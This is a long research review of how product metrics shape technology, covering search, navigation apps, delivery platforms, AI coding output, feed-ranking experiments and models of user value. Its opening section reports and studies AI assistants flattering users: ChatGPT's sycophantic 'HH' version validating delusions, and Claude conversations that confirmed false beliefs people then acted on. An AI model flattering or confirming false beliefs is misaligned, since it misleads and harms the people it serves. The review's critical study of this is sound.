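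The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a *New York Times* investigation which found that daily and weekly return rates had become ChatGPT's main measures of success. A version called "HH" internally did best in A/B tests because people came back more often, but the team in charge of the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. If this account is right, tracking return visits as well as immediate ratings didn't protect users, because the flattering version did better on both.

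The episode is good evidence that approval and return visits can favour behaviour that a company considers harmful. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good.

### What the evidence of 2026 adds

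In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for signs that Claude might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

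In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk of these problems were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Developers also train assistants using preference models, which predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes scored the riskier answer higher and didn't reliably discourage such answers.

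The researchers also found about 50 cases in which people seemed to have acted on false beliefs that the assistant had confirmed, for example by ending relationships. Most of these people still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. In another 50 or so cases, people sent personal messages that the assistant had written for them, often regretting it immediately. A developer that judged its assistant by users' final opinions would therefore miss most of the harm from the false beliefs, though it would notice much of the harm from the messages.

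High ratings for risky conversations don't prove that training on ratings causes the risk. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may like having someone else decide for them. Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or something else had changed.

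Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models that serve people's wellbeing, argues that sycophancy is predictable when ratings reward affirmation, because models then learn to equate support with agreement. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested the usual explanation, which blames preference training, on three open models whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers that people or programs prefer.

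Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training. On a test of whether models flatter people who ask for advice, the three models scored between 41% and 53% after learning to predict text and between 75% and 84% after learning to imitate examples. Preference training then changed each score by no more than four percentage points. Across three tests of the three models, it increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible than users' preferences.

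This is a strong objection to the claim that approval training is the main source of sycophancy in every model, but it doesn't rule out approval metrics as a cause of sycophancy in products. The three models learned from prepared sets of preferred and rejected answers, whereas OpenAI added a signal from the people using its product. Developers also often take example answers from existing models that have already had preference training, so the examples may pass on a preference for flattery from that training. GPT-4o's launch went wrong partly because OpenAI used approval to decide whether to release the model. Such a test can favour a sycophantic version whatever caused the sycophancy.

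OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are often a sign of usefulness, but they can also be a sign of dependence. Someone who gets good help with their taxes may not need ChatGPT again for months, while someone whose delusions it confirms may come back every night.

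## Are efficiency metrics more neutral than engagement metrics?

A company that wants people to finish what they came to do and then leave could measure how quickly they finish. An efficiency metric compares what somebody achieves with the time or effort it takes. It seems more neutral than an engagement metric because saved time is useful whatever a person wants. If someone renews a passport online in 5 minutes instead of 20, the passport office has saved them 15 minutes without needing to know how they will spend it.

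Efficiency metrics also avoid two problems with engagement metrics. A company that saves its users time leaves them more for other activities, whereas increasing time spent leaves them less. And when people do a task like filling in a passport form, their impulses rarely conflict with what they want on reflection.

But calculating efficiency requires deciding what counts as a finished task and whose time or effort to include. Both answers are obvious for the passport and less obvious in search, navigation, delivery work and programming.

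### Searching less and coming back more

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave people very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and clicked on more adverts because these now looked relevant by comparison. The executives' main long-term goals included a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success. Kohavi and colleagues compare it to a shop raising its prices, which brings in more money until the customers go elsewhere.

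To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is uninformative because experimenters decide how many people see each version. Queries per session should fall, because someone who finds an answer at once doesn't need to search again. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people bring more of their questions to Bing. An invented example with 1,000 users shows how the total number of queries can mislead.

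| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing results | 10 | 2 | 20,000 |
| Results with the bug | 10 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
| Better results | 11 | 1.7 | 18,700 |

A company that counted only queries would launch the bug and reject the better results.

Queries per session is an efficiency metric and a better guide than total queries, but it can also fall because people give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want it to fall only if people complete their tasks, but task completion is hard to determine from a log. A search looks successful if someone accepts a wrong answer about a drug dose after one query, and unsuccessful if someone happily spends an evening making forty queries about the Ottoman navy. The metric favours quick answers over exploration, and it doesn't measure the effect on the websites that supply the answers, which lose a visitor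 whenever the search page makes a click unnecessary.

Sessions per user can reveal some of these failures, but it is a retention metric, so it also rises if people come back out of habit. Bing weighs such measures of user experience against revenue, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, a book chapter by Kohavi and two co-authors. Someone therefore has to decide how much revenue would justify a worse search experience.

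### The fastest route and the people beside it

Drivers tell a navigation app where they want to go, and most apps then look mainly for the fastest route. Some of the resulting harm falls on people who aren't using the app. Communications of the ACM's *You Can Get There From Here* describes Hall Lane in Newtown, Connecticut, a country road that normally carries 125 to 150 vehicles a day and is so narrow that two small cars may not be able to pass each other. Whenever there was a delay on the nearby interstate, apps sent about 600 drivers down the lane, including some in buses or in lorries with 50-foot trailers. At least three heavy vehicles got stuck, and the town eventually made the lane one-way.

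Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic jam by GPS*, found similar problems in 90 news articles, including congestion, pollution, accidents and damage. Towns had responded by closing streets, lowering speed limits and banning turns. Berkeley, California, put giant flowerpots in its intersections. The pots slow the traffic, so the app calculates a longer travel time and stops recommending the street. The city had to increase the travel time because the app's calculation doesn't include noise or danger.

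An app that counts only the driver's minutes favours drivers in the argument about who should put up with traffic. Drivers can fairly reply that Hall Lane is a public road and that its residents drive past other people's houses too, but the app is built as if the argument were already settled.

However, navigation apps may not typically push extra traffic onto quiet lanes. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic concentrated on fewer roads and shifted towards major ones. In Milan, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on highways and main roads rose from 10% when nobody used an app to 26% when everybody did. The researchers simulated typical traffic conditions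 and deliberately left out accidents, which send drivers down Hall Lane, so both accounts can be true.

In heavy traffic, the apps reduced total emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit often shrank as more drivers did. In Rome, widespread use of Bing Maps raised emissions by 9%. Even a TomTom setting designed to save fuel showed a similar pattern.

Everyone can lose time even if each driver takes the fastest route available. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains this with the Braess paradox, in which a new road makes every journey slower. Suppose six drivers cross a town by two routes, which each have one narrow street and one wide road, in opposite orders. A narrow street takes 10 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it, and a wide road takes 50 minutes plus 1 minute for each driver on it. With three drivers on each route, everyone takes 30 +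 53 = 83 minutes.

The town then builds a link that lets drivers use both narrow streets and avoid the wide roads. The link takes 10 minutes plus 1 for every driver on it. The first driver to try it crosses in 81 minutes but adds 10 minutes to three other people's journeys. Others follow, until two drivers are using each of the three routes. All six now take 92 minutes, and none can save time by switching routes alone.

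Google has tested whether a navigation app can work better by taking other drivers into account. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) reports a six-month experiment in ten American cities. On some days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city and onto routes that took about as long. On other days it worked as usual. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different route, but speeds rose by about 2% on the congested stretches and 0.35% across all the affected roads. Drivers who didn't use the app benefited too. These gains are small, but routing each driver separately had not produced them. Larger gains might require sending some people on slower routes, and Google would then have to decide how much it may delay one driver to save time for others.

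Travel time also leaves out some of the driver's own interests. During wildfires around Los Angeles in 2017, some apps directed drivers onto dangerous roads because those roads were empty. *Modeling the Travel Time-Pollution Exposure Trade-off in Urban Route Choice* (2026) found that the median healthier route reduced exposure to air pollution by about 42% compared with the shortest route, but took about 28% longer. The healthier routes also used more local streets, so an app that recommended them could send more traffic past people's homes.

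### Is the trip worth making?

An evening at a disappointing restaurant is wasted even if the route there was fast. An app that suggests destinations as well as routes needs to compare each outing with what the person would otherwise have done. Uğurel and Yabe made this comparison in a simulation, scoring each outing by its enjoyment minus the time and money spent getting there. The ordinary recommender, which ranked places by signals such as popularity and proximity, left 43.8% of travellers better off than their own choice would have, but 39.7% worse off.

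Withholding suggestions that fell too far short of a traveller's best option reduced the share of travellers who were worse off to 31.3%. That is a fall of about a fifth, not the 30% that Uğurel and Yabe report. A recommender with perfect knowledge of everyone's tastes still left 27.8% worse off, partly because it didn't account for congestion. The travellers were artificial, so these percentages aren't estimates for real cities.

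### Delivery deadlines and red lights

In paid work, people often have to hurry to meet a goal that someone else set. Food-delivery platforms track whether each order arrives on time. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* explains that riders' pay depends on how many orders they deliver, that they face penalties for lateness, and that they often have to make up for delays caused by restaurants, traffic or bad weather. Suppose a platform allows 30 minutes for an order. If the kitchen takes 10 minutes, the rider has 20 for the ride, but if the kitchen takes 18, the rider has 12.

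*Workers' Health under Algorithmic Management* reports that some riders make up the time by speeding, running red lights and skipping lunch and toilet breaks. *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, a text-mining study of what riders say about their work, found that running red lights was among the most prominent subjects. Many riders said they would stop at them if they had enough time.

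*Delivery workers' subordinate work in delivery platform companies and street accidents* found that delivery workers ran red lights even though 88% of them wore helmets. People who break traffic rules have a motive to blame somebody else, but the high rate of helmet use suggests these workers aren't just making excuses. If they simply didn't care about safety, we would expect fewer of them to wear helmets. Wearing a helmet takes almost no time, whereas waiting at a red light can make an order late.

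This evidence doesn't separate the effect of deadlines from that of pay, since a rider who earns per delivery has a reason to hurry even without a deadline. Riders also differ, and in one set of interviews newer couriers felt more pressure to be quick than experienced ones, who had learned to pace themselves. Still, a platform that judges riders by punctuality gives them no credit for stopping at a red light, and its metric leaves out pedestrians crossing the road.

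### Twice as much code

Programmers' output is harder to count than deliveries because it has no obvious unit. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

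The company reached the target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3. By comparing developers before and after they started using AI, He and colleagues estimate that adopting and using it raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI, because it reached all developers at once.

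Goodhart's law predicts that people tend to game a target like this, and the easiest way would be to split one change into several. The developers apparently didn't do this, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The growth was also strongest in new features and bug fixes, not in routine maintenance. These figures don't measure how useful the extra code was.

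The extra work fell on the people who review code, whom the metric left out. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the checking. Developers didn't have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure wouldn't detect code that works today and that nobody will understand in two years. Most reviewers surveyed elsewhere for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pull requests since AI-written ones became common, and said low-effort submissions from newcomers added to the pressure.

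A count of pull requests may also be a poor measure of how much software reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimated how much output rises once a developer has adopted three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, and found that the increase depends heavily on how output is measured.

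| What the researchers counted | Output as a multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review changes and prepare each release, and AI has sped up this work less than writing code. In the four app marketplaces they looked at, more new apps were appearing, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

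Every row in the table could serve as a measure of productivity. A company encourages its developers to write more code if it sets targets for lines of code, or to finish their work if it sets targets for releases, but neither target measures whether anyone wanted the software.

### Who decides what is finished, and who keeps the time?

Efficiency metrics are closest to neutral when the user chooses the task, can tell when it is done, and bears most of the downsides of doing it quickly. Renewing a passport and looking up a bus timetable both meet these conditions. The company still makes a value judgement when it decides to pursue speed, but it needs to add few values of its own because the user has chosen the aim. Engagement metrics rarely have this advantage, because people often open a feed without a definite task.

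Efficiency metrics seem less neutral when the user hasn't decided what counts as finished. Someone who asks for help with an essay may want to hand it in tonight or to learn how to write, and the tool that finishes the essay fastest could keep them from learning. People also do some things because they enjoy spending time on them, so a two-minute summary of a novel doesn't help someone who wanted to spend the weekend reading it. If a company judges all its features by speed, it will tend to favour people who want results over people who enjoy or learn from the work.

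The original argument also assumes that people keep the time they save. Passport applicants do, but a rider who finishes early can be given another order. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI helped developers produce code faster, but they didn't get shorter hours. Their active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. The employer had decided in advance how the saved time would be used, by asking for twice as many pull requests.

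## What happens when a feed is ranked by something else?

A company that ranks its feed by predicted engagement could rank it by something else. Researchers can test whether the choice matters by leaving the app in place and changing which posts people see first. If different rankings lead people to different opinions or habits, ranking by engagement is value-laden by effect.

### The 2020 election experiments

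During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta tested three changes to the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part. One group got a chronological feed, another saw fewer reshared posts, and a third saw less content from sources that shared their politics.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) found that people given a chronological feed spent substantially less time on Facebook and Instagram and were less active there. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Facebook's usual ranking had therefore been limiting some untrustworthy content while showing people more uncivil posts, so a company that switches to a chronological feed reduces some problems and worsens others.

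None of the three changes affected political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, one of the researchers. This is good evidence against the simple explanation that Americans dislike the other party because of engagement ranking. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is neutral, because people's habits changed even though their opinions didn't. Milli and colleagues also point out that the chronological-feed experiment couldn't capture how a ranking changes what people post. A politician who had learned to write for Facebook's algorithm had no reason to stop when only a few thousand users were seeing posts in a different order.

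### Switching the algorithm on

The Meta experiments took the algorithm away from people who were used to it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also tested introducing an algorithmic feed to people who had been using a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had previously used the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so some people switched feeds and others kept the one they had.

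| Share of participants who | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

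Switching the algorithm on made people more engaged and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations overall. Switching it off had no significant effect on people's views. About three times as many people took part in the switch-off test, so a small sample doesn't explain the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow may explain it. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. People who switched to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to a chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The Meta experiments may have found no effect on attitudes because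 their participants kept the same friends and pages when they switched to a chronological feed.

Another possible explanation is that people who used the chronological feed react differently to unfamiliar posts. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so these people had chosen to switch. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

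The experiment tested X's 2023 algorithm as a whole, including any preferences of its owner, so it can't show that optimising for engagement caused the conservative shift. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarisation, party loyalty or wellbeing, so someone who measured only those outcomes would have concluded that the choice of feed didn't matter.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

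In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one element of X's algorithmic feed rather than comparing the feeds that X offers. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. Flagged posts made up about a tenth of what people normally saw.

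The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, the extension pushed flagged posts far down some people's feeds and added extra flagged posts to other people's. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

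People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare this to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first is compatible with anything from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be an unlikely coincidence. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

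Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their experiment was too small to rule one out. People who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in their control group. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07%, compared with 0.52% in theirs. If these differences were real, they would matter a great deal to X.

### Five rankings on three platforms

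In September 2024, Stray, Baker and colleagues began a much larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). They tested five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, for up to six months around the US election. They chose three through a competition among researchers and the other two themselves. Before a platform showed its posts to a participant, a browser extension sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, remove some or add others. Each of the 9,386 participants got one of the five rankings or, in the control group, the platform's own.

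Several of the rankings use "bridging", which means favouring posts that people value on both sides of a divide or that encourage constructive conversation.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
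| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources of varied politics, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 |

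All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation, but the experiment couldn't reliably distinguish one ranking's effect from another's. The researchers combined the estimates, as they had planned in advance. The combined estimate was a fall in affective polarisation of 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. In America, that gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth.

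Stray and colleagues describe the result as similar to Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but the two figures measure different things. Piccardi's figure is the change in warmth towards the other party. In the larger experiment, part of the 1.5 degrees came from people cooling towards their own party, so warmth towards the other party rose by less than 1.5 degrees.

The result could also be luck, though a small real effect is more likely. The researchers planned ten main outcomes, and even if none of them had changed, ten independent tests at the usual threshold would produce at least one "significant" result about 40% of the time. But three outcomes were significant, all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect by another method.

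The rankings also made people's experience slightly worse. Participants reported whether, on each platform, they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something bad for the world. An index of their answers fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which lowered the index by 0.068 and 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that these rankings may have replaced posts people valued with posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow.

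Wellbeing, empathy for the other side and support for political violence didn't change significantly. Even Add News didn't improve people's knowledge of the news. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

A company choosing between these rankings would have to decide how much unpleasantness to accept in exchange for a little less hostility. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" looks like the best compromise, because it reduced polarisation about as much as "Add News" without significantly worsening people's experience.

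### Turning down the loudest users

All five of those rankings depended on someone's definition of good content. William Brady, who led the study of outrage on Twitter, wanted to avoid relying on one. He and his colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who used Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, and randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, to imitate platforms such as X, and another was chronological. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of a small number of extreme and very active users.

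Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement feed contained roughly 37% more moral outrage than the chronological one before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. The engagement feed also contained 57.3% more political posts after the election, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). People with this feed thought the users around them were more hostile to the other party. But they didn't post, like or share differently, and hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic posts.

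The diversified feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election they said they enjoyed Bluesky more. This is evidence against the idea that people want the hostile posts an engagement feed gives them. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers used their own version of an engagement feed. People saw more politics on the chronological feed in the Meta experiments, but less on the chronological feed on Bluesky. The content that engagement ranking favours therefore seems to depend on the platform and the details of the formula.

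Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team was "not making any claims about what is good or bad", only making feeds more representative. Northwestern went further, saying that the design made toxic posts less likely and constructive dialogue more likely. Even on Brady's account, the feed isn't neutral, because the team decided that it should represent people more equally and give less weight to how much they post. This is the same kind of decision as the newspaper's choice between drawing a candidate and drawing a party. It may well be a good decision, but a prolific user with a large following could reasonably object to it.

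### Feeds that seem insightful

Rankings can affect more than enjoyment and hostility. In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (2026), Jason Burton and two colleagues tested whether they also affect how accurate people's beliefs are. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts arguing about six topics, including religion and forecasts about society. Another 1,000 people stated their beliefs on the same topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

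The researchers chose the three posts in one of five ways: at random, by total engagement, by approval from the reader's own political side, by approval from both sides, or by how much they were likely to improve the accuracy of the group's beliefs. Choosing posts by approval from the reader's own side left people with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than any other method did. Readers also rated those posts more insightful.

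This is a problem for the argument that a company should give people what they respond to. Most people who read about a topic want to know the truth about it, but in this case the feed they liked was the worst at helping them learn it. People can't easily correct for this, because a misleading post that seems insightful gives them no reason to look elsewhere.

*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) reports that neither alternative was better in every situation. Ranking by approval from both sides increased agreement on only some topics, and the method designed for accuracy worked mainly where a question had an objective answer. The feeds were also very short, with only three posts, and the researchers didn't test whether people would return to them.

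### How much do such small effects matter?

The field experiments found small effects on attitudes, probably in part because of their designs. The browser extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray and colleagues recruited people whose social media use was at least 30% on a computer. If the effect is proportional to the share of use that the extension reached, ranking phone feeds as well would make it at most about three times as large, or 0.09 standard deviations, which is still small.

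The rankings also changed only the participants' feeds. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts larger effects if a whole platform adopted one of the rankings. People who are less polarised share less polarising material, so their friends would see less of it, and journalists and politicians might write more constructively if that brought them more readers.

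The first prediction is plausible, but creators could respond to a new ranking with tricks as well as better work. The researchers had to drop one of their measures, meant to detect nuance, because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, people could have improved their ranking by writing more words. Similarly, a politician who learned that a system rewards compassionate language could add some to an attack.

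Other features of the experiments may have made the effects look larger than normal. All the experiments that reduced affective polarisation took place around a presidential election, when feeds contain a lot of politics. Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. In the larger experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. People dropped out at similar rates under every ranking, so comparing the rankings is fair, but those who stayed may not resemble ordinary users.

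A small effect can still be worthwhile if it lasts and is easy to produce. Other ways of reducing polarisation, such as arranging a conversation with someone from the other party, shift people by 5.4 degrees on average, but the effect wears off and somebody has to organise each conversation. A platform can apply an alternative ranking to every feed every day. Stray and colleagues think six months was long enough for people to get used to the change, though they haven't shown that the benefit would last if the old ranking returned.

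### Did the better rankings cost engagement?

The title of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge paper claims less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", but the paper's figures support this for one platform out of three. Whether the changes are large depends on how long people use each site, so the table shows them as a share of an illustrative 10 or 20 minutes a day.

| Platform | Change in minutes a day | If people normally spend 10 minutes | If people normally spend 20 minutes |
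|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | −0.37 | −3.7% | −1.9% |
| Reddit | −0.20 | −2.0% | −1.0% |
| X | +0.32 | +3.2% | +1.6% |

A change of 22 seconds a day on Facebook is trivial to a user, but companies care about changes of this size, such as the 2.10% gain in time spent that LinkedIn reported. Meta's researchers proposed stopping routine changes with an expected loss of more than 1%. The total loss looks smaller when the three platforms are added together, but Meta gets nothing from the extra time spent on X.

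The paper's text makes a more cautious claim than its title. It concludes that reducing polarisation does not *necessarily* conflict with a business that depends on engagement, and the result for X supports this. Four of the five rankings appeared to increase time spent on X, though the researchers don't know why. That could not have happened if X's default ranking had already maximised time spent, so X can't defend the default as commercially necessary.

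By contrast, the fifth ranking, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced time on X and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. A company couldn't assume that a ranking that worked on one platform would work on another.

Time spent is also only part of what a company means by engagement. The researchers had planned to measure how often people liked, shared or commented on the posts they saw, but a software fault spoiled the count of posts seen on Facebook. The time people spent does not show whether they would stay with a platform for years, which Cunningham says company leaders care about most.

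## Can a product measure and optimise what users value?

Most of the rankings in those experiments relied on researchers' ideas of good content. A company could instead try to work out what each user values and rank by that. Nobody can observe value directly, so the company has to infer it from evidence such as clicks, survey answers or the settings people choose.

### Value as a hidden variable

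Psychologists have a similar problem when they measure intelligence. They treat it as a hidden variable, one they can't observe but that affects things they can, such as answers to test questions. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) applied this approach to recommendations on Twitter. They define a variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and estimate P(V=1 | behaviours), the probability that the user values the item given everything they did with it. A company can then optimise this probability instead of a weighted sum of actions.

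Suppose users value half of all items, a prior probability of 0.5. They click on 30% of the items they value and 20% of the others. Out of 1,000 items, they click on 150 that they value and 100 that they don't, so the probability that they value a clicked item is 150/250, or 0.6. If they share 5% of the items they value and 1% of the others, the probability that they value a shared item is 25/30, or about 0.83. A share is therefore stronger evidence of value than a click, and this comparison doesn't require anyone to choose a weight for either.

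The company can't look up these percentages, because it doesn't know which items people value. It needs an anchor, a strong signal whose meaning the designers are willing to assume. Milli, Belli and Hardt used Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

In a simple version of the method, the anchor is enough to recover the figures above. Suppose that, in the logs, users click on 25% of all items but only 20% of those they mark "See less often". If the marked items are typical of everything users don't value, the click rate for unvalued items is 20%. The rate for valued items is then 30%, since the average of 20% and 30% is 25%. Similarly, if users share 3% of all items and 1% of marked ones, they share 5% of the items they value.

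The prior, meaning the assumed share of items that users value, is a guess, but it matters less than the anchor. If users valued only 20% of items, the probability that a user values an item, estimated from the same logs, would be 0.36 after a click and 0.73 after a share, so a share would still be the stronger sign of value.

### Where the designers' judgement enters

Designers also have to specify which behaviours depend on which. If people can share an item only after clicking on it, a click adds no information beyond the share, and the two together still give 0.83. Treating the two as independent would give 0.88.

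Mistakes about this structure can cause larger errors when they involve the anchor. People often open a tweet before deciding that they don't want others like it, so marked items may get extra clicks. Suppose people click on 40% of marked items for this reason. The simple method would then estimate that they click on only 10% of the items they value, and would treat a click as evidence that they *don't* value an item.

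Milli, Belli and Hardt encountered this problem in real data. They fitted their model to three days of interactions between millions of users and Twitter's notifications about recommended tweets. When they left out the link between opening a notification and pressing "See less often", most actions lowered the estimated probability that the user found value below the prior of 0.5. Adding the link changed the results.

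| What the user did | P(V=1) without the link | P(V=1) with the link |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification in the app | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watched the tweet's video | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Followed a link in the tweet | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Spent more than 12 seconds on the tweet | 0.245 | 0.948 |

Both columns use the same data and the same anchor. The researchers preferred the second because it fitted their expectations, for instance that almost any action should raise the probability of value. Those expectations are reasonable, but they partly determined which model the researchers treated as correct.

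The full model also needs an estimate of how often people open notifications they value. To get one, the researchers compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They warn that the estimate is rough, because an algorithm optimised for clicks may attract more clicks without providing more value. If so, the new measure partly reflects the old engagement objective.

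The choice of anchor largely determines what "value" means. Someone who replies to a tweet in anger may not think to press "See less often", and the model would then count the reply as strong evidence of value. Milli, Belli and Hardt themselves mention angry replies as a reason to distrust engagement. On X, people's replies matched their values much less closely than their likes did. The researchers considered anchoring on favourites instead, but people also use those to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

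Still, the method has advantages over choosing weights by hand. In the model, a long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the person came in by opening the notification (0.906), but weaker evidence if they were already in the app (0.641). A weighted sum would normally count the time equally in both cases. A company can also re-estimate the model when behaviour changes. For example, watching a video presumably became a weaker sign of interest once videos started playing automatically.

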